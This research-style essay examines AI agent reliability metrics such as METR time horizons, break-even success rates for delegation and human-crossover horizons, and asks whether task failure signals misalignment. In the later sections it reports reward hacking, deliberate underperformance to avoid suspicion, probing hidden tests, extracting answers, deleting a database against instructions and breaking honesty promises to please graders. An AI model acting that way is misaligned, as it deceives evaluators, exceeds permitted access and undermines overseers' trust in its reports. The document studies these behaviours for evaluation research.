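METR's weakest reason is its expectation that T99 follows the same trend as T50. Nobody has measured T99 for any model, and the T50 and T80 trends match closely partly because both horizons are read from a two-parameter curve.

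An evaluator can track high reliability without reporting a horizon, by measuring the failure rate on tasks of one length. A few hundred sound tasks of about ten minutes each would show whether that rate had dropped from 4 percent to 1 percent between one generation of models and the next. The evaluator wouldn't need to fit a curve, and errors in the tasks would be the same for every model.

Hamilton's much larger estimate, of more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, is for a different purpose, telling the Weibull and log-logistic curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01 percent. Hamilton gives the same rate for both curves, presumably by mistake, so the calculation can't be checked exactly. The estimate is reasonable if one rate is about four times the other, because an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 0.01 percent and 0.04 percent requires about 15,000 independent tasks.

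Telling the curves apart takes fewer tasks at 99 percent success. The log-logistic curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicts that the model fails 1 percent of 38-second tasks. The Weibull curve through the same T50 and T80 predicts 1.6 percent, and distinguishing the two would take about 2,300 tasks. A Weibull curve with the lower κ of 0.6 predicts about 4.5 percent, which about 125 tasks would be enough to test. A suite large enough to measure T99 could therefore rule out the more pessimistic curves, even if it couldn't distinguish the closest two.

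### Auditing the tasks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tried to remove the errors from fifteen benchmarks on subjects such as school mathematics and reading comprehension. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected mistakes in the answer key and deleted badly written questions. In SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, 30 of the 300 questions were faulty, and these accounted for about three quarters of the models' apparent errors. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent errors came from faulty questions.

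Real failures remained, and some followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus to get 737, but then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on about 20 percent of similar problems where the answer was a prime number, and less often on others. A benchmark without such problems would miss this weakness no matter how many times the model took it, which is why METR asks for diverse tasks as well as a large number of them.

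The audited benchmarks are still too small to support a claim of 99 percent reliability. A perfect score supports a success rate of just under 99 percent on the largest, which has 274 questions, and 97 percent on the smallest, which has 100. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that with so few questions there may be little difference between a model with no errors and one with an error rate of 1 percent.

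Their method also misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the wrong answer. When they compared 100 of their questions with an audit by human experts, the two disagreed on one, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so the human audit already had an error rate of 1 percent. The benchmarks contain no coding or tool use, and checking a long agent task takes far more expert time than checking a word problem.

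### Allowing for errors in the curve

Another approach is to leave some errors in the data and let the curve account for them. Barry's curve does this by assuming a 99.5 percent ceiling. Estimating the ceiling would take a lot of data, since an agent would need 598 independent successes on trivially easy tasks to show that its ceiling is above 99.5 percent.

Evaluators also can't use the curve to distinguish broken tasks from an agent's lapses, since neither depends on task length. Comparing runs across several models would help, because almost every run on a broken task fails, whichever model attempts it, while lapses are scattered across tasks. Without that comparison, evaluators have to guess how much of the shortfall is due to the agent.

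### Forecasting rare failures

Evaluators could also try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) did this for harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. It estimated, for each test query, the probability p that the model produces the behaviour. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the largest ones grew predictably as the number of queries increased. The method takes the ten largest values, converts each to the score −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among many more queries.

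When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The equivalent for T99 would be to run a few hundred tasks many times each, then forecast the agent's chance of failing the task it is most likely to fail among several thousand.

A factor of ten is too coarse for this purpose, because it separates 99 percent reliability from 99.9 percent. With a slope near 1, it would also change T99 about tenfold. The forecasts depend on only ten values and assume that later queries resemble the test queries. The largest extrapolation tested was a factor of 1,000. The forecasts took little compute mainly because the researchers could usually read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. An agent can fail a task in many ways, so evaluators would have to estimate each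 probability from repeated runs.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model, and can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

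This method reduces the number of runs needed, but the shortage for T99 is of tasks. It would probably also work less well for agents, because the weight is a product over every word the model writes and could vary enormously over a long run.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If ordinary tasks are anywhere near as sensitive to wording, evaluators should reword a task each time they run it. Eight versions of a task would then provide more information than eight identical runs, although they wouldn't reveal weaknesses on kinds of task the suite leaves out.

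## Which success rate should count as reliable?

No single success rate makes an agent reliable enough for every job. One way to set the threshold is to weigh the harm of an unnoticed failure against the value of a success, which can give a threshold anywhere from a few percent to 99.9 percent. Another is to ask how often a person would succeed at the same task. That approach has produced a horizon of 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, because the calculation is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data.

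### The cost of an unnoticed failure

Suppose a successful run is worth V to the person delegating a task, and a failure that nobody notices costs C. An agent that succeeds with probability p is worth using if its average gain is at least as large as its average loss:

pV ≥ (1 − p)C, so p ≥ C/(V + C)

Suppose a success saves $1,000 of an engineer's time (V) and an unnoticed fault costs $49,000 to fix (C). Then C is 49 times V, and the agent breaks even at a success rate of 49/50, or 98 percent. A 95 percent threshold suits jobs where C is 19 times V, and a 99.9 percent threshold suits jobs where C is 999 times V. The 50 percent horizon is the right one when C equals V.

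If C/V is the same for tasks of every length, the longest task worth delegating on METR's curve is T50 × (V/C)^(1/β). When the slope β is 1, this is T50 × V/C. An agent with a T50 of 12 hours could then be given tasks of up to 12 hours when C equals V, but only up to about 15 minutes when C is 49 times V.

In its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR warns that tasks that are both critical and hard to verify need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. Both conditions matter because a failure that someone catches in time usually costs much less than C.

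### How checking lowers the threshold

Suppose a check costs k and catches a share d of failures, and that a failure does no harm once someone catches it. The break-even rate becomes

p ≥ ((1 − d)C + k) / (V + (1 − d)C)

The table gives this rate for checks that cost 5 percent of V.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure | No check | Check catches 90% of failures | Check catches 99% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
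| C = V | 50% | 14% | 6% |
| C = 19V | 95% | 67% | 20% |
| C = 49V | 98% | 84% | 36% |
| C = 999V | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91% |

When C is 49 times V, the longest job worth delegating to the same agent with a slope of 1 is 15 minutes. A check that catches 90 percent of failures raises that to about 2 hours 20 minutes. At METR's current doubling time, horizons would take about 14 months to grow that much.

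Some work can be checked this quickly. When Kwa and colleagues gave agents real issues from METR's own code, the staff who maintained the code needed 3.5 minutes on average to score an attempt. Fixing the issues took those staff between 5 minutes and almost 4 hours. Outside contractors needed 8 minutes to score an attempt and agreed with each other much less, so quick checking may depend on having an expert available.

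AI systems are less dependable checkers, at least of their own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They recreated each agent's first complete solution, scored it with the benchmark's official tests, and compared the score with the agent's own check. The agents almost always checked their work but caught only 61 percent of wrong solutions. When a check found no fault, the solution was correct only 52 percent of the time.

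That last figure is low partly because most of the first solutions were wrong. At the rates Luo and colleagues report, a clean check multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 2.3. An agent whose first solutions were right 90 percent of the time would be right about 95 percent of the time after a clean check, still below the 98 percent break-even rate. METR scores only what the agent submits, so its success rates already include the benefit of such self-checks, and only a further check can lower the break-even rate. A second AI system that also caught 61 percent of failures would lower it only to 95 percent.

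Checking agents' work may also become harder as they take on longer tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts push up the cost of verifying it. It predicts that companies will deploy unverified work instead of slowing down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes delegating routine tasks with little overhead and checking critical ones thoroughly, with mandatory checks in areas such as financial transactions and health data.

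A longer horizon doesn't necessarily reduce supervision work in proportion, either. METR points out in its note that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

### Who wants 95 or 99.9 percent, and who finds 50 percent useful?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview by calling 50 percent success a low bar and arguing that a chart at that level does not address reliable performance at all. Some commentators had said that the model had outgrown METR's tasks, but Marcus replied that it still had plenty of headroom at 80 percent success, and more at 95. He is right that the tasks are hard enough, since the model's T80 is about three hours and the longest tasks take 30 hours. But the suite has too few tasks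 to establish 95 percent success at any length beyond a few seconds.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that real tasks often require a success rate of 95 percent or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example. It said this helped explain why so much work that takes people less than an hour had not been automated. It also acknowledged that the right general figure was unclear, as expected if the figure depends on C/V and on the quality of checking.

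The LessWrong user who asked METR for a 99.9 percent horizon was thinking of research, where each step builds on earlier ones. If a single unnoticed error spoils a 100-step project, the project succeeds 90 percent of the time when each step is 99.9 percent reliable, but only 13 percent of the time when each step is 98 percent reliable. Another user guessed that many machine-learning experiments fail anyway, and pointed out that researchers can run them in isolation and stop them when they use too many resources. That is a good answer for failures people can see, but an experiment that wrongly appears to have worked can mislead every later step.

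People who find the 50 percent horizon useful tend to have other decisions in mind. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm. Someone who wants to cause harm and loses little by failing can keep trying, so a low threshold is appropriate for assessing that risk.

A low threshold also makes sense for software that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes demonstrations in which AI systems completed software projects that would take people months or years. It cites the rapid growth of T50 in 2025 as further evidence of progress. With a check as good as the one in the table's last column, even 36 percent success is enough when C is 49 times V.

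### When the alternative is a person

The formulas so far compare using an agent with not doing the job. Usually the alternative is a person, who also fails sometimes. If the person succeeds with probability q, a finished job is worth W, and using the agent saves S in labour, unchecked delegation pays when

p ≥ q − S/(W + C)

The more harm a failure would do, the closer this threshold is to the person's own success rate. The agent can be somewhat less reliable than the person only when the saving from using it is large compared with that harm.

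*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a model of this kind to show how a worker and an employer can disagree about when to delegate. In its worked example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. If doing the job by hand takes the worker 3 units of effort, the worker's threshold, the AI success rate above which delegating is better, is 0.75 − 3/14, or 54 percent. The employer counts only 30 percent of that effort as a loss, so its threshold is about 72 percent. Because the AI's success rate falls between the two thresholds, handing over the job unchecked benefits the worker but hurts the employer.

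In this model, the gain from delegating is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. A slight change in the ability to spot errors can switch the worker between doing the work, delegating it with checks and delegating it without them. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's failure rate, so a better AI gives the worker less reason to check. Huang and colleagues find that this can leave the employer worse off even though the AI has improved.

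### The human-crossover horizon

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies the human standard to METR's data. It argues that a fixed threshold is a poor test of human-level ability, because people also succeed less often as tasks get longer. It instead defines an agent's horizon as the longest task at which the agent is at least as reliable as METR's human contractors. This is the length at which the two fitted curves cross:

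H = (h^β / h_p^β_p)^(1/(β − β_p))

Here h and β are the agent's T50 and slope, and h_p and β_p are the same figures for people. GPT-5 had a T50 of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84. The contractors had a T50 of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56, so their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. Their low Weibull shape value reflects the same pattern. The curves cross at 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours. GPT-5 is more reliable than the contractors on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones.

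At the crossing point, both succeed on only about 36 percent of tasks. The crossover horizon is therefore not a high-reliability horizon, and the success rate it requires falls as the horizon grows. The contractors' curve implies about 3 percent success on one-month tasks, apparently with a month counted as 720 hours. With METR's working month of 167 hours, the curve would imply about 7 percent.

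The crossover horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for T50 over the same period. If both trends continued, the crossover horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and T50 would do so in November 2030. But most of the difference in growth rate follows from the formula for the crossover horizon. If every agent has a slope of 0.84 and the human curve stays fixed, the crossover horizon is proportional to roughly the cube of T50, so it would double about every 2.2 months even if only T50 improved.

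*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that H is growing faster than exponentially because the agents' slopes are approaching the human slope. Once the slopes match, an agent that is better than humans stays ahead at every task length, so H becomes infinite. The fitted trend reaches that point in September 2026. However, the slopes are noisy, and the test favouring this trend over an exponential one depended heavily on which models it included. METR's later results do not show the slopes flattening steadily, and a slope shared by all models predicts held-out results better than separate slopes.

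### Why 444 billion minutes can become 36

Each fitted curve is a straight line when plotted as log-odds against the logarithm of task length. When two lines are almost parallel, a tiny change in either slope moves their crossing point a long way. Claude Opus 4.5's original slope was very close to the human slope, which put the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. At that length, both curves give a success rate of only a few in a million. The curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, crossed the human curve at 440 minutes.

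Since METR doubts that its contractors had good reasons to persist, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also tries a stronger human baseline. It assumes that people would succeed on 50 percent of 16-hour tasks instead of the 22 percent on the fitted curve, and leaves their success rate on one-minute tasks unchanged. This shortens Opus 4.5's horizon about 12-billion-fold to 35.9 minutes and reverses the order of the two models, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon is now slightly longer at 39.4 minutes.

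METR's revised figures for Opus 4.5, a T50 of 4.9 hours and a T80 of 49 minutes, also reduce the crossover with the original human curve to only a few days. This comparison mixes METR's old and new task suites, but it suggests that the enormous figure came mainly from an unreliable slope.

An agent can also score higher on this measure by becoming less dependable on short tasks. If GPT-5's T50 stayed at 137 minutes but its slope fell from 0.84 to 0.65, its T80 would drop from about 26 minutes to 16, while its crossover would rise from four and a half hours to about 20. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* acknowledges that the 444 billion figure should not be taken literally and calls for better human baselines.

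### What did the human failures mean?

People succeeded in 286 of the 558 attempts that METR timed on its longer tasks. Some of those who failed lacked the right expertise, and others gave up because of the pay scheme or for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption. These failures are weak evidence of how often a suitable, motivated person would succeed. Taken literally, the fitted curve implies that METR's contractors reach 98 percent success only on tasks of a few seconds, yet employers routinely trust professionals with much longer jobs.

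Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. This matters less for the T50 trend, which covers several orders of magnitude, than for the crossover, which depends on the exact slope of the human curve. Paying people better and matching them to tasks more carefully would help. But even a good baseline of isolated attempts would understate the reliability of a working team, whose members can ask colleagues, correct mistakes after feedback and have their work reviewed.

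### What this means for delegated alignment research

Alignment research includes jobs at both ends of the table. An agent might write the code for an experiment, where tests can catch many mistakes and a failure often requires only another run. For that work, T50 may be too strict. Another agent might judge whether a safety method works. If it wrongly concludes that the method works and nobody notices, a developer could rely on a faulty safeguard in a powerful system, and C could be far more than 49 times V.

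Extrapolating with the slope shared by all models gives Mythos Preview a T98 of about ten minutes. That estimate applies to clearly specified software tasks, and agents do worse when instructions are vague and feedback is poor, as is often the case when judging a safety method. When C is 49 times V, a check that caught 90 percent of failures would raise the longest job worth delegating to more than two hours. But nobody has shown that checks on alignment research catch that many failures, and deliberately hidden errors would be even harder to catch.

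Comparing agents with humans does not give an easy threshold either. When failures are very harmful, an agent has to be about as reliable as the researcher it replaces, and METR's contractor data cannot be used to estimate how often alignment researchers reach the right conclusion. The developer also bears only part of the harm from a faulty safeguard, so its break-even rate may be lower than the rate the public would choose, like the worker's in Huang and colleagues' example.

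## Does failing a task mean being misaligned?

Failing a task usually doesn't mean that an agent is misaligned, since it may simply lack the skill. An agent that passes may also have cheated. A pass-or-fail score reflects misaligned behaviour only if that behaviour spoils the result or a reviewer notices it. Reliability is still somewhat related to alignment, because people can't leave an agent to work unchecked if it often does something other than what they asked. But one can improve while the other gets worse, possibly in part because agents are trained to succeed on graded tasks.

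### Five ways a run can go wrong

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a shop's refund software, and automated tests check whether the fix works.

| What goes wrong | Example | Score | Evidence of misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | The agent never finds the fault | Fail | None |
| Careless slip | It finds the fault but edits the wrong copy of a file | Fail | Little |
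| Reward hacking | It changes the tests so that they accept broken code | Pass, unless a reviewer notices | Strong |
| Harmful side effect | It fixes the fault but deletes customer records that the tests don't cover | Pass | Strong if it knew the records mattered |
| Deliberate underperformance | It knows the right fix but submits a worse one | Fail, or pass if the worse fix is good enough | Strong |

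The score treats deliberate underperformance like a missing skill, and it treats undetected reward hacking and harmful side effects like honest success.

Some real cases fit more than one row. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites one from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It cheated and underperformed in the same run, and a scoring program could easily have recorded an ordinary good result.

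It is also hard to tell whether a failure comes from inability or unwillingness. METR's contractors who gave up early because of the pay scheme got the same score as those who lacked the skill. We also can't tell from the score whether OpenAI's o1 would have succeeded if it had continued with the tasks it abandoned.

### Why dependable work might indicate alignment

For someone who delegates a task and doesn't check the result, the cause of a failure may matter less than the damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The damage was the same whether the assistant misunderstood the instructions, lost track of them or disregarded them.

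An agent with a high success rate also can't often refuse, give up or visibly sabotage the work. This is an advantage of a high threshold, but it covers only misconduct that makes the agent fail, and only on the kinds of task in the suite.

A more ambitious argument is that unreliability may be the main danger from advanced AI. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether very capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. If the second kind of failure dominates, making agents more reliable would directly reduce the danger.

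### Consistent errors and random errors

To separate the two, Hägele and colleagues usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if its mistakes are random.

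On a pass-or-fail test that a model passes with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p. Of this, (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so the error-incoherence for a single test is p. Agent A from earlier, which always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never the rest, has an error-incoherence of 0. Agent B, which has an 80 percent chance of solving each task, has an error-incoherence of 80 percent.

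Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

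Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though this second trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

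Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Averaging the answers from several runs reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't always undo an action, such as deleting a file, and try again.

Neither the bias nor the variance in an agent's errors is enough to tell what the agent was trying to do. Bias includes any mistake that an agent repeats, even one caused by missing knowledge, so agent A's errors are all bias however good its intentions. Variance can include misconduct. For example, an agent that sabotaged a random one percent of its runs and succeeded in the rest would have an error-incoherence of 99 percent.

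The effect of model size may also partly reflect improvement. When a model goes from never solving a problem to solving it half the time, its error-incoherence on that problem rises from 0 to 50 percent. Improvement can't explain the difference between long and short runs on the same question, since their accuracy was similar, so the result for length is stronger.

METR's data suggest that failures are less chaotic. If GPT-5 has an even chance on each task in the third near its T50 where its results are mixed, its error-incoherence across all tasks near its T50 is only about 17 percent, because most of its failures are on tasks it never solves. Zhao also tentatively finds that stronger models are more consistent on METR's tasks, which is further evidence against a hot mess.

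The choice of tasks also limits what *The Hot Mess of AI* can establish about bad aims. Measuring bias requires a correct answer, so the researchers mostly chose tasks with well-defined targets, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks matched what developers wanted. They worry that where the objectives don't match, the mismatch could cause most of the error as models improve. They therefore see their results as a reason to work more on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

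### Princeton's four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University also argue that average success hides too much, but they break reliability down differently, into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources |
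| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is |

The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates conversations between customers and an airline's service desk. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. They ran each agent on every task five times under identical conditions, and also tested it with reworded instructions, altered formats and deliberate tool faults.

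The outcome consistency of a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of them succeed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the original formula contained a statistical mistake that gave every task with mixed results a zero. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36.

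The main conclusion still held after the correction and the addition of newer models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents handled tool failures well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make some of them fail.

These scores don't measure success or alignment. An agent can get a good consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. One agent had 17 percent accuracy and another had 71 percent, but both had an overall consistency score of 0.72.

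Cheating can also produce a good score. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA set-up, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer to each task. In many other cases, agents went straight to websites with copies of the benchmark's answers. The team has since closed these routes. An agent that looked up every answer would have been accurate and consistent without solving any of the tasks.

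Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity ranges from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that caused a catastrophe in one run in 100 and otherwise behaved perfectly would still score 0.99, so the rate of serious violations needs separate attention even within the safety dimension. The researchers treat safety as a hard constraint, so other improvements can't offset any decline in it.

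Even the safety score combines different kinds of failure. On τ-bench, a language model checked whether agents verified customers' identities, avoided unauthorised changes, resisted attempts to get around the airline's policy and charged the right amounts. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, which may just be an arithmetic error. Newer models broke these rules less often, but this could be due to better arithmetic, a stronger tendency to follow the rules, or both.

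Rabanser and colleagues exclude alignment from their study. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's intentions.

### Reliability can change while aims stay the same

Khanal and colleagues measured how success declines with task length in three kinds of work. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks, divided equally among the three kinds of work and four length bands. They ran each task three times with each of two agent set-ups. With the simpler set-up, average success fell from 76 percent on tasks of up to five minutes to 52 percent on tasks of two hours or more. The table gives their partial-credit score, which is 1 for a completed task and lower for a partly completed one.

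| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The scores for software fell by half, while those for documents hardly changed. The number of steps explains this better than alignment does, since it would be odd to conclude that these models are well aligned when they process documents and poorly aligned when they write code. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise found that the structure of a task affects the rate of decline almost as much as the model's capability does.

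Khanal and colleagues argue that as tasks get longer, success rates fall faster than they would if every step had the same independent chance of failure. But their two examples are weaker models, and their strongest models don't follow the pattern. They treat a task in the 30- to 120-minute band as having about four times as many steps as one in the shortest band. If failures were independent, DeepSeek V3's pass rate would fall from 93 percent on the shortest tasks to 74 percent in the longer band, but it fell only to 85 percent. The researchers also stopped runs that used too many tokens or kept repeating the same action, so those limits may have contributed to some failures on long tasks.

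Some failures looked like the "hot mess" that Hägele and colleagues describe. Khanal and colleagues counted a "meltdown" when an agent's choice of tools suddenly became disorganised. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19 percent, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious strategies. A model can therefore complete more long tasks than other models and still behave more erratically when it fails.

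*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that agents can become less reliable without any change to the models. It made up to 60 percent of calls to simulated online services fail or stall. The share of tasks an agent completed at least once in three runs barely changed, but the share it completed in all three fell by up to 24 percentage points. The models' aims were the same throughout, so a fall in reliability alone is poor evidence of a change in alignment.

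### Harm during a successful run

*Claw-Eval* is also the source of the claim that evaluations miss 44 percent of safety violations if they ignore how an agent reached its result, but its experiment tested something slightly different. Ye and colleagues compared two ways of grading more than 2,000 runs by five models. One combined fixed rules, such as a ban on a particular action, with a language model for open-ended judgements. The other used a language model alone, which saw the grader's code and the whole conversation, including every action the agent took with its tools. It lacked only the server logs and a record of the final state of the files.

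The 44 percent figure means that the language model missed 12 of the 27 violations that the rules caught. When Ye and colleagues also gave it the logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. It sometimes excused what the agent had done. A language model can therefore read a full transcript and still overlook forbidden actions. A grader that saw only final results might miss more, but this comparison didn't test one. With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two thirds.

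*Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for broken rules in runs that had received full marks. Of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, 48 broke at least one required procedure, so counting only final results can hide misalignment. But many violations were trivial. In the wider set of 140 runs, the most common one that the paper describes was messaging the customer and using a tool in the same turn, which the instructions prohibited. Other runs skipped a required tool, which risked a wrong calculation. Counting broken procedures without regard to their consequences can therefore exaggerate misalignment.

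Failures also differ in how much harm they do. An agent that reports that it can't fix the refund software gets the same score as one that sends refunds to the wrong customers, so two agents with the same T99 could do very different amounts of damage in the one percent of runs that fail. The decision to delegate a task should account for the harm an unnoticed failure would do, but the horizon doesn't measure it.

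*Claw-Eval* sets the score for the whole run to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action, so an agent can't make up for harm by finishing the task. But a dangerous action then looks much like a failure to do any of the work, unless the evaluator also reports the two separately.

An agent's work can also pass its tests and still be poor. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it uses a scoring program. The gap is more likely to reflect incomplete or careless work than dangerous behavior, but it still means that a pass can overstate how fully an agent did what its user wanted.

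### Counting cheats both ways

METR tries to keep one form of misconduct, reward hacking, from inflating its horizons. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Under METR's standard rule, a run confirmed as cheating counts as a failure.

Counting cheats as successes would have raised the T50 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 24-fold or more, compared with about 1.4-fold for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on one task by hiding code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and on another by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

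Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the 95 percent interval for T50 ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The standard T50 counts cheating as failure, so it understates the model's ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. The standard T50 does respond to alignment, since it would rise if a later version stopped cheating and solved the same tasks honestly. But it would also rise if the later version cheated just as often and reviewers failed to notice.

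Like broken tasks, confirmed cheating affects high thresholds most. If reviewers catch an agent cheating in one run in 50 at every task length, its success rate can't reach 99 percent, so it has no T99. Users would be right not to rely on it, but they couldn't tell from the missing T99 whether the cause was cheating or careless slips, so evaluators should also report the rate of confirmed cheating.

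METR believes that this rate also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on capability, not alignment. Its concerns about the model's conduct came from what it observed during the runs and from incidents that OpenAI shared.

### When training teaches agents to please the grader

A model can learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards, even when its users want something else. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. When the grader rewards exactly what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves like an aligned one, and both can pass every task. A task suite with clear instructions and accurate scoring therefore can't distinguish them, no matter how many tasks it has or how high a success rate it requires.

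To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If both copies then write in the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The researchers taught these preferences through training because a capable model might recognise preferences stated in a prompt as a test and respond accordingly.

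The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short coding tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. These versions had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones.

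In another test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. According to the documents, either the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
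|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

An evaluator who scored only completed tasks would count the broken promises as successes. In this setting, a higher success rate means worse behaviour.

The test doesn't show how often the released o3 behaves this way, because the released model had further training. The earlier version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before, so both sets seem to have made honesty more prominent. The comparison between the two sets is more informative than any single percentage. The size of the effect varied between the coding evaluations.

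Other evidence in the study supports a link with cheating. Højmark and colleagues compared an open OpenAI model with a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the altered version. This seriously weakens the case for treating a longer horizon as progress in alignment, because developers can lengthen horizons by training models to succeed on graded tasks, and the same training may make the models' behaviour depend more on what the grader prefers.

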